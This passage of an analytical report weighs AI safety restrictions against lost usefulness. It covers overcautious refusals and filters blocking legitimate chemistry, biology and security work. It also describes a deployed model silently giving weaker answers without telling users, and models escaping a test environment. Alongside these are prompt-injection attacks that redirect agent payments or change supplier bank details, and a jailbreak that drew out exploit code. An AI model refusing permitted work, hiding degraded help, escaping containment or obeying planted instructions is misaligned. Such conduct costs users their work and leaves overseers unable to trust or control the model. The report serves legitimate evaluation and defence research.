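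Alhindi reports no significant drop in completed tasks, but the completion rate fell from 68% to 58%, which means about a seventh fewer tasks were completed. With only 37 tasks, each run three times, a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Each task's permissions also came from the benchmark's reference solution. A real deployer has no such solution and would probably grant more permissions, which would let more attacks through.

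Every attack that still succeeded in Alhindi's experiment used only functions that the user's task needed. About half of them used the payment function to send money to the attacker. Permission to use that function did not limit who could be paid, and a rule on recipients would close this gap. The strict allow-list in *aiAuthZ* had such a rule, but it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which accounts for the fall from 100% to 80%.

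The value of a restriction also depends on how often agents encounter planted instructions. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains them and the ten-point loss in Alhindi's experiment is real. Out of 100,000 tasks, 100 would contain an attack, and the restriction would prevent 41 successful attacks. It would also cause about 10,000 ordinary tasks to fail, or roughly 240 for each attack prevented. That may be worthwhile for an agent that handles a company's payments but not for one that books restaurant tables.

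### Newer models and harder tasks

Most of these experiments used older models that were easily fooled by planted text. The two current models in the *aiAuthZ* experiment each resisted all 20 attacks without any defence, so by the benchmark's scores the allow-list had a drawback but no benefit. It did block seven calls that the models made towards the attacker's goal, and 20 attacks are too few to show that a model is safe. Still, a restriction chosen for an older model can lose most of its benefit on a newer one without its drawbacks shrinking.

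Testing against a fixed set of attacks can also make a restriction look more effective than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) let an attacking model rewrite its planted text after seeing which versions worked. PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, then let 28% through. Of the five defences that had almost completely stopped the standard attacks on that model, only Progent remained effective.

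AgentDojo's tasks are unusually easy to complete under restrictions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information, so an agent that sticks rigidly to its first plan looks both safe and useful. The paper introduces 60 tasks that all require agents to adapt and to follow helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. On these tasks, nearly all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Agents using the tool filter or CaMeL failed many tasks because these defences depend on the initial plan. Agents using Progent also failed many, because the right permissions are harder to choose when there are more tools.

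Open-ended tasks are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says instead of naming a particular action. People delegate this way to avoid spelling everything out, so restrictions are most needed on the tasks where they most interfere with the reason for using an agent.

### Permissions across a team of agents

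Checking agents one at a time can miss a risk that arises when they work together. Alhindi built an accounts office with five agents, each of which satisfied the Rule of Two. One could only read suppliers' emails, while others could see private records and make payments. However, text could still pass from the first agent to the others.

In 40 test runs, an email contained a planted request to change a supplier's bank details. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 runs, and the agent changed the details in 7 of those. No money was lost in the test, but the next payment would have gone to the wrong account.

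Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The office could work this way because it needed only those four facts. The same restriction would prevent the agents from answering a supplier's question or understanding a complaint.

### Whether to open a web page at all

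A second risk of browsing tools is that users with harmful intentions may use them to find help. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested how often models open a page for such a user. They gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a real and relevant web page. In a control condition, they asked the models only to summarise the same page.

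Depending on the model, the agents opened the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests and 95% to 100% of the summaries, so they could use the tool and were somewhat selective about when they did. The topic alone did not explain the difference, because when the researchers kept the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational, six of the models opened the page almost every time. The seventh, Mistral-7B, did so for only 33% of these legitimate requests.

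Once a model had opened a page for a harmful request, it gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average. But a model could also give a harmful answer without opening the page. Mistral-7B opened only 8% of the pages and still gave harmful answers to 67% of the harmful requests, mostly from memory. A ban on browsing would do little to make that model safer, and its users would lose the summaries.

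Written warnings against unsafe browsing reduced page visits for harmful requests by 14.2 percentage points on average. With the strongest combination of warnings, models still opened 6% to 72% of the pages. The researchers tested the warnings only on harmful requests, so the effect on legitimate browsing is unknown.

Refusals in the answer are a poor measure of what the agent did. In 33.6% of the cases where a model opened a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. That mattered little here because the tool only fetched a stored page, but with a payment tool, the same pattern would mean that the agent sent the money despite refusing. The study covers one read-only tool and models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. Three commercial models showed a similar contrast, opening 21% to 44% of the pages for harmful requests and 93% to 99%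 for summary requests.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt seems to avoid the problem of lost tasks, since the user can always say yes, but it takes up the user's attention. Shi and colleagues argue that asking about every tool call takes so much effort that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. People who see many harmless prompts may also start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue, so that the prompts interrupt their work without protecting anyone.

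A user who approves 20 actions per working day and encounters one planted instruction a year would see about 5,000 approval prompts for each one that matters. The deployer's records would show the approved actions and completed tasks, but not how much time the user spent on the prompts or whether they read the one that mattered.

Progent reduces the number of prompts by prompting the user only when a change would widen the agent's permissions. In the AgentDojo experiments, 6% of changes would have done this, so a system that prompted the user for every change would interrupt them about 17 times as often. A sandbox can also reduce prompts. If nothing inside it can do lasting damage, the software needs to prompt the user only when the agent tries to access something outside it.

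Shi and colleagues also compared ways of answering requests to widen permissions. When the system approved every request automatically, as a user who never reads them would, 1.0% of attacks succeeded. With careful human review, none did, but that condition assumed an ideal reviewer who had strong security awareness and rejected suspicious recipients. The comparison suggests that the rules provided nearly all the protection. Refusing every request stopped more attacks than approving every request, but it also kept the agent from completing the emailed to-do list, because the agent gets the necessary permissions only after reading the list.

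### Cutting off the network

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes a blunter approach and closes most of the routes by which data could leave. OpenAI first offered it to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting's help page, the restriction to stored pages can leave search results out of date or missing. Besides live browsing and Agent Mode, users also give up:

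- Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many sources
- Most images in answers, apart from those ChatGPT generates itself
- File downloads for data analysis, although users can still upload files themselves
- On personal accounts, many functions of connected applications, including the shopping and personal finance features

There are security reasons for some of these losses. For example, ChatGPT has to contact an outside server to display an image from the web, and the image's address can carry private text to that server.

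Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of an attack, sending data out, but it does not remove the planted instruction. A stored page or uploaded file can still mislead ChatGPT into giving a wrong answer. OpenAI also warns that data could still leave through connected applications that an administrator has left on, or through unforeseen methods. The setting does not affect network access in the programming tool Codex, where users can instead restrict the agent to a list of approved web domains.

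Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which makes the mode considerably less inconvenient. Someone who needs today's news can keep the protection in their other chats. However, users are most likely to turn it off when they want live web pages, which is also when the agent may encounter new planted text.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI applied a similar restriction to itself. To contain its most advanced models, it removed live internet access from their training, which restricts development rather than deployment. Leaving even a partial connection may let a model escape. In July 2026, according to Alhindi, OpenAI models got out of a test environment through a flaw in the software that fetched program packages, which was the environment's only route to the outside. Users lose no function directly when training goes offline, but they could still lose out later if models that have practised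 only on stored or simulated websites turn out to be worse at using real ones.

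## Tests of filters on legitimate requests

A filter that screens users' requests is harder to test than an agent in a simulated office. Software can check whether the agent finished its task, but testing a filter requires someone to decide first which requests were legitimate. Researchers invent test requests, collect them from real users, or run a filter on live traffic without acting on its decisions. Each method can make a filter look much better or worse than it is.

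### Where the test requests come from

A synthetic benign prompt is a harmless request written to look dangerous. One example in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) is "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Researchers know every prompt is harmless, so they can count every refusal as a false positive. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest, the first benchmark of this kind, with 250 hand-written prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts.

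Synthetic prompts can overstate how often systems block legitimate requests, because few people ask questions chosen to look dangerous. They can also understate it once developers have tuned their systems on the public prompt sets. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of benchmark prompts to six models in August 2026 and found that the older sets now produce few refusals. A test also has to count blocks by a provider's separate filter, which Jordan recorded separately from the models' own refusals.

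Prompts collected in the field show how people in a particular job phrase their questions. But they leave out people who have stopped asking because they expect a refusal, and researchers often cannot tell whether a stranger's request was legitimate.

In a shadow run, the filter checks live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. This gives the best estimate of how often the filter will block requests. It does not show which of those blocks would be mistakes, because the total includes both misuse and false positives. It also cannot show whether blocked users would reword their question or give up.

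Someone therefore has to read the flagged cases, and the result depends on who does. In *Owner-Harm* (2026), a new safety filter for agents ran in shadow mode beside an older one for 30,204 calls. By the paper's count, the new filter correctly flagged 157 calls that the older one had allowed, and wrongly flagged four. The new filter's developer made these judgements from a sample, knowing what the filter had decided. If an independent reviewer had disagreed about a quarter of the 157, the number of mistakes would have risen from 4 to about 43.

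### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working computer systems from professional attackers. The users were therefore known to be legitimate.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
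| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

Attack vocabulary means any of 11 terms such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts without these terms as equivalent in meaning, but they were separate prompts, often about different tasks, so subject matter may explain part of the gap. In a further analysis, attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them well.

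Models more often refused students who said they were on the defending team, perhaps because people trying to get around safeguards often make the same claim. When the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This drop may overstate the effect, because they reworded prompts that a model had already refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without any change. The samples are also small. The published rates imply that about 135 prompts included a statement of authorisation. The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50% for prompts with both a statement and attack vocabulary, seems to be based on about ten prompts.

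Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help" and "potentially malicious". An ordinary explanation of a computer virus could contain the second phrase. In a check of 200 answers, this method flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The published agreement figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals and that 5 of the 100 unflagged answers were. Unflagged answers are much more common in the full set, so missed refusals could roughly offset false flags there. The true refusal rate could therefore be higher than the measured 12.2%, which the paper calls an upper bound. The comparison between tasks is less reliable, because answers about malware are especially likely to contain the misleading phrases.

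Of these 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 only 6.6%. Newer models still have the problem, according to *CyberDualEval* (2026). Five of the seven closed models it tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, even the 157 requests for demonstrations that the benchmark rated as lower-risk. Those five correctly complied with 37.6% to 72.4% of acceptable requests.

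The refusals in the competition study also came from the models' training, not from a separate filter. A deployer can loosen a filter for a security team whose identity it has checked, but it cannot switch off a trained refusal in the same way. The study is therefore better evidence of how closely defenders' requests resemble attackers' than of how often a deployer's filter would block defenders' requests. The paper does not report whether teams with more refusals did worse in the competition.

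### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has measured the drawbacks of a separate filter more directly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each topic, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

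An early prototype was very hard to get past. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of trying, no tester got the protected model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, did much better:

| Measure | Result with the classifiers |
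|---|---|
| Attempts to obtain a harmful answer that succeeded | Fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals in 5,000 live conversations | Rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Computing cost | Rose by 23.7% |

The thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate therefore belong to different filters. Researchers tested the improved version with automated attempts to get past it, not with human testers. It refused only about 19 more conversations, and the low rate is partly due to the narrow topic. When the researchers applied the improved method to a broader list that included biological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on live traffic was about 1.74%.

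Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the design in two ways. The new classifier reads the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. To save computing, a probe first checks everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a slower and more accurate classifier. The paper compares four systems:

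| System | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost of the filter (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less computation. If the 2025 design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

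Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusal rate in a month-long shadow run that began in December 2025. They compare it with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests a reduction of almost 90%. The reduction is only about a third when measured against their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design, and two other systems in the table had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The safety ranking is also uncertain because testers found only one serious weakness in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. A second would have doubled the rate to 0.010 per thousand attempts and put the system behind both intermediate designs. Still, there is strong evidence that a filter can stop most harmful answers while blocking very little ordinary traffic.

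### Current benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 pair legitimate requests with risky ones, so a model cannot score well by answering everything or refusing everything. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks that differ mainly in the target. The target is a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from a toxin or tightly regulated pathogen.

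The 19 models tested refused between 0% and 91.5% of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both models refused all of the riskiest tasks, so the added strictness blocked no more of them. Grok 4.20 separated the two groups better, refusing 3.0% of the harmless tasks and 81.7% of the riskiest. But the benchmark counts every refusal of the riskiest tasks as a success, even though those tasks also describe legitimate research.

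*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. Depending on the model and the agent software, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused 4%. The design makes filters look bad because the routine tasks were full of suspicious words and the hazardous ones avoided them, though a competent attacker would avoid them too.

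Results were much more favourable on a third benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). It tested 52 models on 144 benign biology questions, and most of the models answered over 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3% and 78.7%, and their refusals were concentrated in questions on risky subjects.

GPT-5.5 refused about 58% of the legitimate requests in *RefusalBench*, 44% in *BioSecBench-Refusal* and no more than about 2% in *BioTIER*. The *BioTIER* questions are mostly short and conceptual, while the requests in the other two benchmarks are for detailed laboratory or design work, so the model would have refused a scientist designing a protein far more often than a student with a textbook question.

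Small changes in wording can affect refusals just as much. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a sure option. In one version of this harmless experiment, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did, and the filter gave no reason for the refusals.

Results can also go out of date within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro, it refused 73.5% of risky questions, up from 45.5%, while its answer rate on benign questions had changed by no more than about 2 points. At least on those questions, stricter protection barely affected legitimate requests.

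### A high rate inside a low average

The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers added refusals in 0.38% of all conversations, but they blocked an extra 3.4% of the chemistry questions that Sharma and colleagues took from a public collection of real chats. On graduate-level chemistry exam questions, the false positive rate was 26%. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives, so better technology should reduce them.

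The overall average barely registers a problem like this, because so few users are chemists. In the following example, the numbers are invented, except that the chemists' rate matches the one for the exam questions:

| Group | Legitimate requests | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research chemists | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 240 | 0.024% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

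Chemists send one request in 1,000 but receive more than half of the wrongful blocks. If each of their requests carries the same independent risk, a chemist who asks ten questions a day has a 95% chance of at least one block that day. Other users asking as many questions would average more than a year between blocks. If the chemists left, the average rate of wrongful blocks would halve.

Exam questions are probably harder for a filter than a chemist's usual work, so 26% may be too high an estimate for real professional work. Even at 3.4%, an agent that makes 20 chemistry requests in one task would have about an even chance of being blocked at least once. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal can end such a task.

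The final 2026 system could have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they report the finished system's refusal rate only as an average over all traffic.

Averages can hide higher refusal rates for other groups of requests as well. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused only 0.44% of medical questions across nine languages, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Those two languages accounted for 14 of the 16 refusals. Refusals were also rare in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions, but they tended to involve high-stakes matters such as the treatment of detainees. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused routine medical exam questions far more often than Anthropic's average for all sessions would suggest.

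## What one deployed system showed: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. It changed the filters three times in the next two months and explained each change publicly. The record is fairly complete, although most of the numbers come from Anthropic.

### A fast release with broad filters

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model through distillation. In the chat applications, a flagged request fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice.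 Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback.

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It extended the block to most of biology and chemistry for Fable 5. A spokesperson called the new safeguards "overly conservative" and said they were necessary for a safe release, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

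Two of Anthropic's tests help explain the change. In one, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models, which had no training for the task, did better than software built specifically for proteins. In the other, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), six teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in language models. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. The sample was very small and the task was protective, but a model that can replace rare expertise in defending crops might also help people without that expertise to attack them.

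The filters apply only to use of the model through the chat product, so they don't protect against theft. Anthropic was worried partly about well-resourced attackers, yet it wrote that a determined state would have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered model, for example by stealing the weights.

Anthropic started with such broad filters to save time. It estimated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. The estimate is plausible, since the more precise version arrived 59 days after the launch. Users seem to have lost little from the strict launch compared with a delay, because biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 in either case and programmers got the stronger model early. But Anthropic gained from an early release too. Goldman (2026) noted in *Anthropic walks back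 covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release.

### Fallback instead of refusal

Users usually lose less from a fallback than from a refusal. Someone whose question went to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 got a less capable model, but still a very capable one. Attackers also got whatever help Opus 4.8 would give, so a fallback makes sense when the danger comes from what only the stronger model can do. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its filters performed about as well as Opus 4.8, as expected from this design.

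Programs that used the model through the API had no automatic fallback by default. They received a refusal with a stated reason, and developers had to write their own way of handling it or opt in to the fallback. Anthropic told developers to plan for this in *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. An agent whose developer had not done so could stop in the middle of a job.

How much users lose in a fallback also depends on which weaker model answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that by August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Claude Opus 5, which answers biology questions without a further fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Users with a flagged question were presumably better off than in June, even if the filter would have flagged the same question then.

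### A limit that users could not see

A separate limit covered frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Fable 5 answered these requests itself, with no fallback, but less well than it could, and users received no notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves Anthropic's original wording, which lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

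Together, those two figures mean that the limit burdens a few customers heavily. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would weaken the responses to 30% of their requests. If they used Claude ten times as much, the share would still be 3%.

Anthropic said the hidden limit was for safety. It worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might pose the same risks as its own but have weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the limit would affect the people most willing to break those terms.

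The policy drew fierce criticism, some of it from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman collected several objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the charge that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, expected the limit to also affect AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

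Howard objects to the restriction itself, and his objection would apply equally to an openly disclosed one, while Lambert objects mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, considered it legitimate for Anthropic not to want others to build frontier models with Fable 5, whether for competitive or safety reasons, but thought that hiding the limit was a serious mistake.

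Anthropic backed down on the secrecy the day after the launch but kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

### What secrecy gains and costs

Anthropic defended the hidden limit by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to build. It said a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests and produce fewer false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, touched on the same weakness in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, writing that the presence or absence of a denial probably leaks information.

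Keeping the limit secret makes it harder to probe, but perhaps not hard enough to deter an AI company. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of a laboratory's test problems, and the hidden limit lowers this to 50%. A laboratory that ran 40 problems likely to trigger the limit, and 40 equally hard problems unlikely to trigger it, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. Testing one rewording then takes dozens of requests instead of one. The organisations that Anthropic most wanted to slow down were also the best placed to notice the limit, because an AI company with its own test problems can make that many requests. It would also know to look, because Anthropic had announced the limit in its system card. A student with one disappointing answer has no way to check whether the limit caused it.

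A hidden limit may affect honest users less often than a visible one but harm them more when it does. If it wrongly affects a tenth as many requests, it is still worse for them overall when each mistake does more than ten times as much harm, which could easily happen. A visible fallback might delay a researcher by a few minutes, while bad advice on a training system, given without warning, could waste days of work and a lot of computing before anyone suspected the source.

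When a limit is hidden, even users it never touches have to wonder whether a poor answer near the restricted subject was an honest mistake or a deliberate one. Users also cannot appeal a decision they do not know about. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it asked users to report requests flagged by mistake and said the reports would help tune the classifiers. A hidden limit prevents such reports, so outsiders would have had difficulty testing the claim of "very few false positives."

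Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard is easier to work around and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a while. That tradeoff seems fair for most users, because they can do something about a mistake they can see. Secrecy is easier to justify where the harm is catastrophic and attackers have few ways to test the answers, but competing AI developers have many ways to test them.

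### Complaints from security and biology

The openly restricted subjects drew different complaints. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, found that asking for secure code counted as security work and led to a downgrade. Another researcher had the same trouble with a code review. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that terms central to routine defence, such as "impact analysis" and the name of the standard catalogue of known software flaws, often sent a request to Opus 4.8.

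Suiche suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems trained on examples, so the filter is probably not a simple word list. But a trained classifier can still rely heavily on vocabulary if security terms appear mostly in the dangerous examples. The student defenders in the cyber competition also got more refusals when they used attackers' words.

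One person from a security start-up defended the strict limits, telling TechCrunch that it was better to catch too many people at such a release and relax the limits later. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, was enthusiastic about the model but thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In biology, the filter sometimes reacted more to who the user was than to what they asked. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at part of the Gates Foundation, filed a bug report about Fable 5 silently switching models in the programming tool Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Users reported that this could happen on the first message. This may be because the filter reads more than the message. Opus 5's cybersecurity checks cover memory, files and search results. If Fable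 5's biology filter works similarly, the project files sent with a disease modeller's greeting could set it off. The bug report also suggests that the promised notice did not always reach the user.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some sessions stopped mid-task. None of these accounts gives a rate, since people whose requests went through had nothing to report. They do identify which kinds of work suffered, and Anthropic did not dispute the general picture. In a June statement, Anthropic cited complaints that the safeguards were too broad as a sign of their strength. Broad filters tend to be harder to get past, but a filter can be too broad in one place and too weak in another.

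### A stricter cybersecurity filter

Anthropic's second change tightened the filters. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The model returned on 1 July, after an interruption under US export controls, with a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

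Anthropic designs its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards) unlock only one narrow behaviour, so when the margin is wide, a successful jailbreak may yield only harmless material that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic put the Amazon technique in this category.

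By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier directly prevented very little harm. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Measured by requests, substitution was close to 100%. The classifier got in the way of people debugging their own code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down a bypass that had taken its product off the market, but outsiders can check whether an older model finds the same flaws.

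The margin may still be worth having if it slows attackers on their way to something worse, but Moussouris doubted that it would. Attackers can use foreign models or models with published weights, while most of the organisations that need help with defence will never qualify for Mythos. She compared this to the 1990s, when US export controls on strong encryption led browsers to ship with encryption that was easy to break. The parallel is imperfect, because a user whose request falls back still gets Opus 4.8, but in both cases the people who rely on a tool for protection bear the loss when it is weakened.

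### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful research and dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm.

In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and support doctors and nurses with more clinical work. If nearly every biology question triggered a fallback at launch, about one in seven still did after the change.

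The remaining blocks covered subjects including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update therefore helped patients and students a great deal but did almost nothing for chemists designing drugs. Anthropic planned to serve such researchers through trusted access.

How much an 85% cut in biology fallbacks lowers the total depends on what share of all fallbacks had been about biology, which surely varies between a chat application and a programming tool. The total falls by 68% if biology accounted for four fifths of fallbacks, but by only 17% if it accounted for one fifth.

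Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the model described in its *System Card* of 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards.

### What the rates measure

The figures for Fable 5 range from a small fraction of 1% to nearly 100%, but they don't conflict, because each measures something different. The outside figures come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the model.

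| Figure | What it counts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by the original hidden limit | Anthropic's estimate |
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Anthropic's early data |
| About 8% | Tasks in a set of ten general tests that fell back, mostly science questions | Artificial Analysis, a testing firm |
| Nearly 100% | Refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI, a testing firm |
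| About 85% | Fall in biology fallbacks after the August update | Anthropic's tests |

The session rate is the easiest figure to misread. The practitioner in SecurityBrief UK took it for a false positive rate of roughly 5%, but it also counts correctly flagged requests, and a session can contain any number of requests. A session rate of 5% would mean that the filter flagged 5% of requests if every session had only one request, but about 0.26% if every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent risk of being flagged.

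Long sessions are also more likely to be interrupted. If each request has a 0.1% risk of triggering a fallback, a chat with ten requests has a 1% chance of at least one, while an agent that makes 500 requests has a 39% chance. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 as furthest ahead of its other models on long, complex tasks, so fallbacks were most likely during the tasks where users had the most to lose from them.

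A rate for each profession would be more useful than either of these, as with the chemists and the 2025 classifiers. Suppose biologists and security specialists account for 4% of sessions, and 90% of their sessions include a fallback, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be about 4.6%, which is still within Anthropic's "less than 5%". These numbers are invented, but Vals AI found nearly complete refusals, which makes such a split believable. Anthropic could publish rates by subject without identifying anyone, although it often cannot tell a professional from a student.

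In its August announcement, Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier reacts to content outside the restricted subjects, which include dual-use research. If the classifier flags a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus, Anthropic counts that as a correct detection, although a broader count would include the researcher as a lost user. Anthropic could therefore reduce its false positives to zero while still excluding virologists with legitimate questions.

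Benchmark scores can hide the loss in another way. Artificial Analysis included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included such answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The blended score is a fair guide for someone using the chat application, but the score that counts refusals as failures is more relevant to a developer who has not set up a fallback.

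A fall in fallbacks also doesn't show whether safety held. Suppose 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter flags 950,000 requests at launch and 142,500 after an update, a fall of 85%. Dangerous requests are so rare that whether the new filter catches all 100 or none changes the second number by less than 0.1%. Anthropic's assurance that the updated classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous material addresses the right question, but "generally" could allow many misses.

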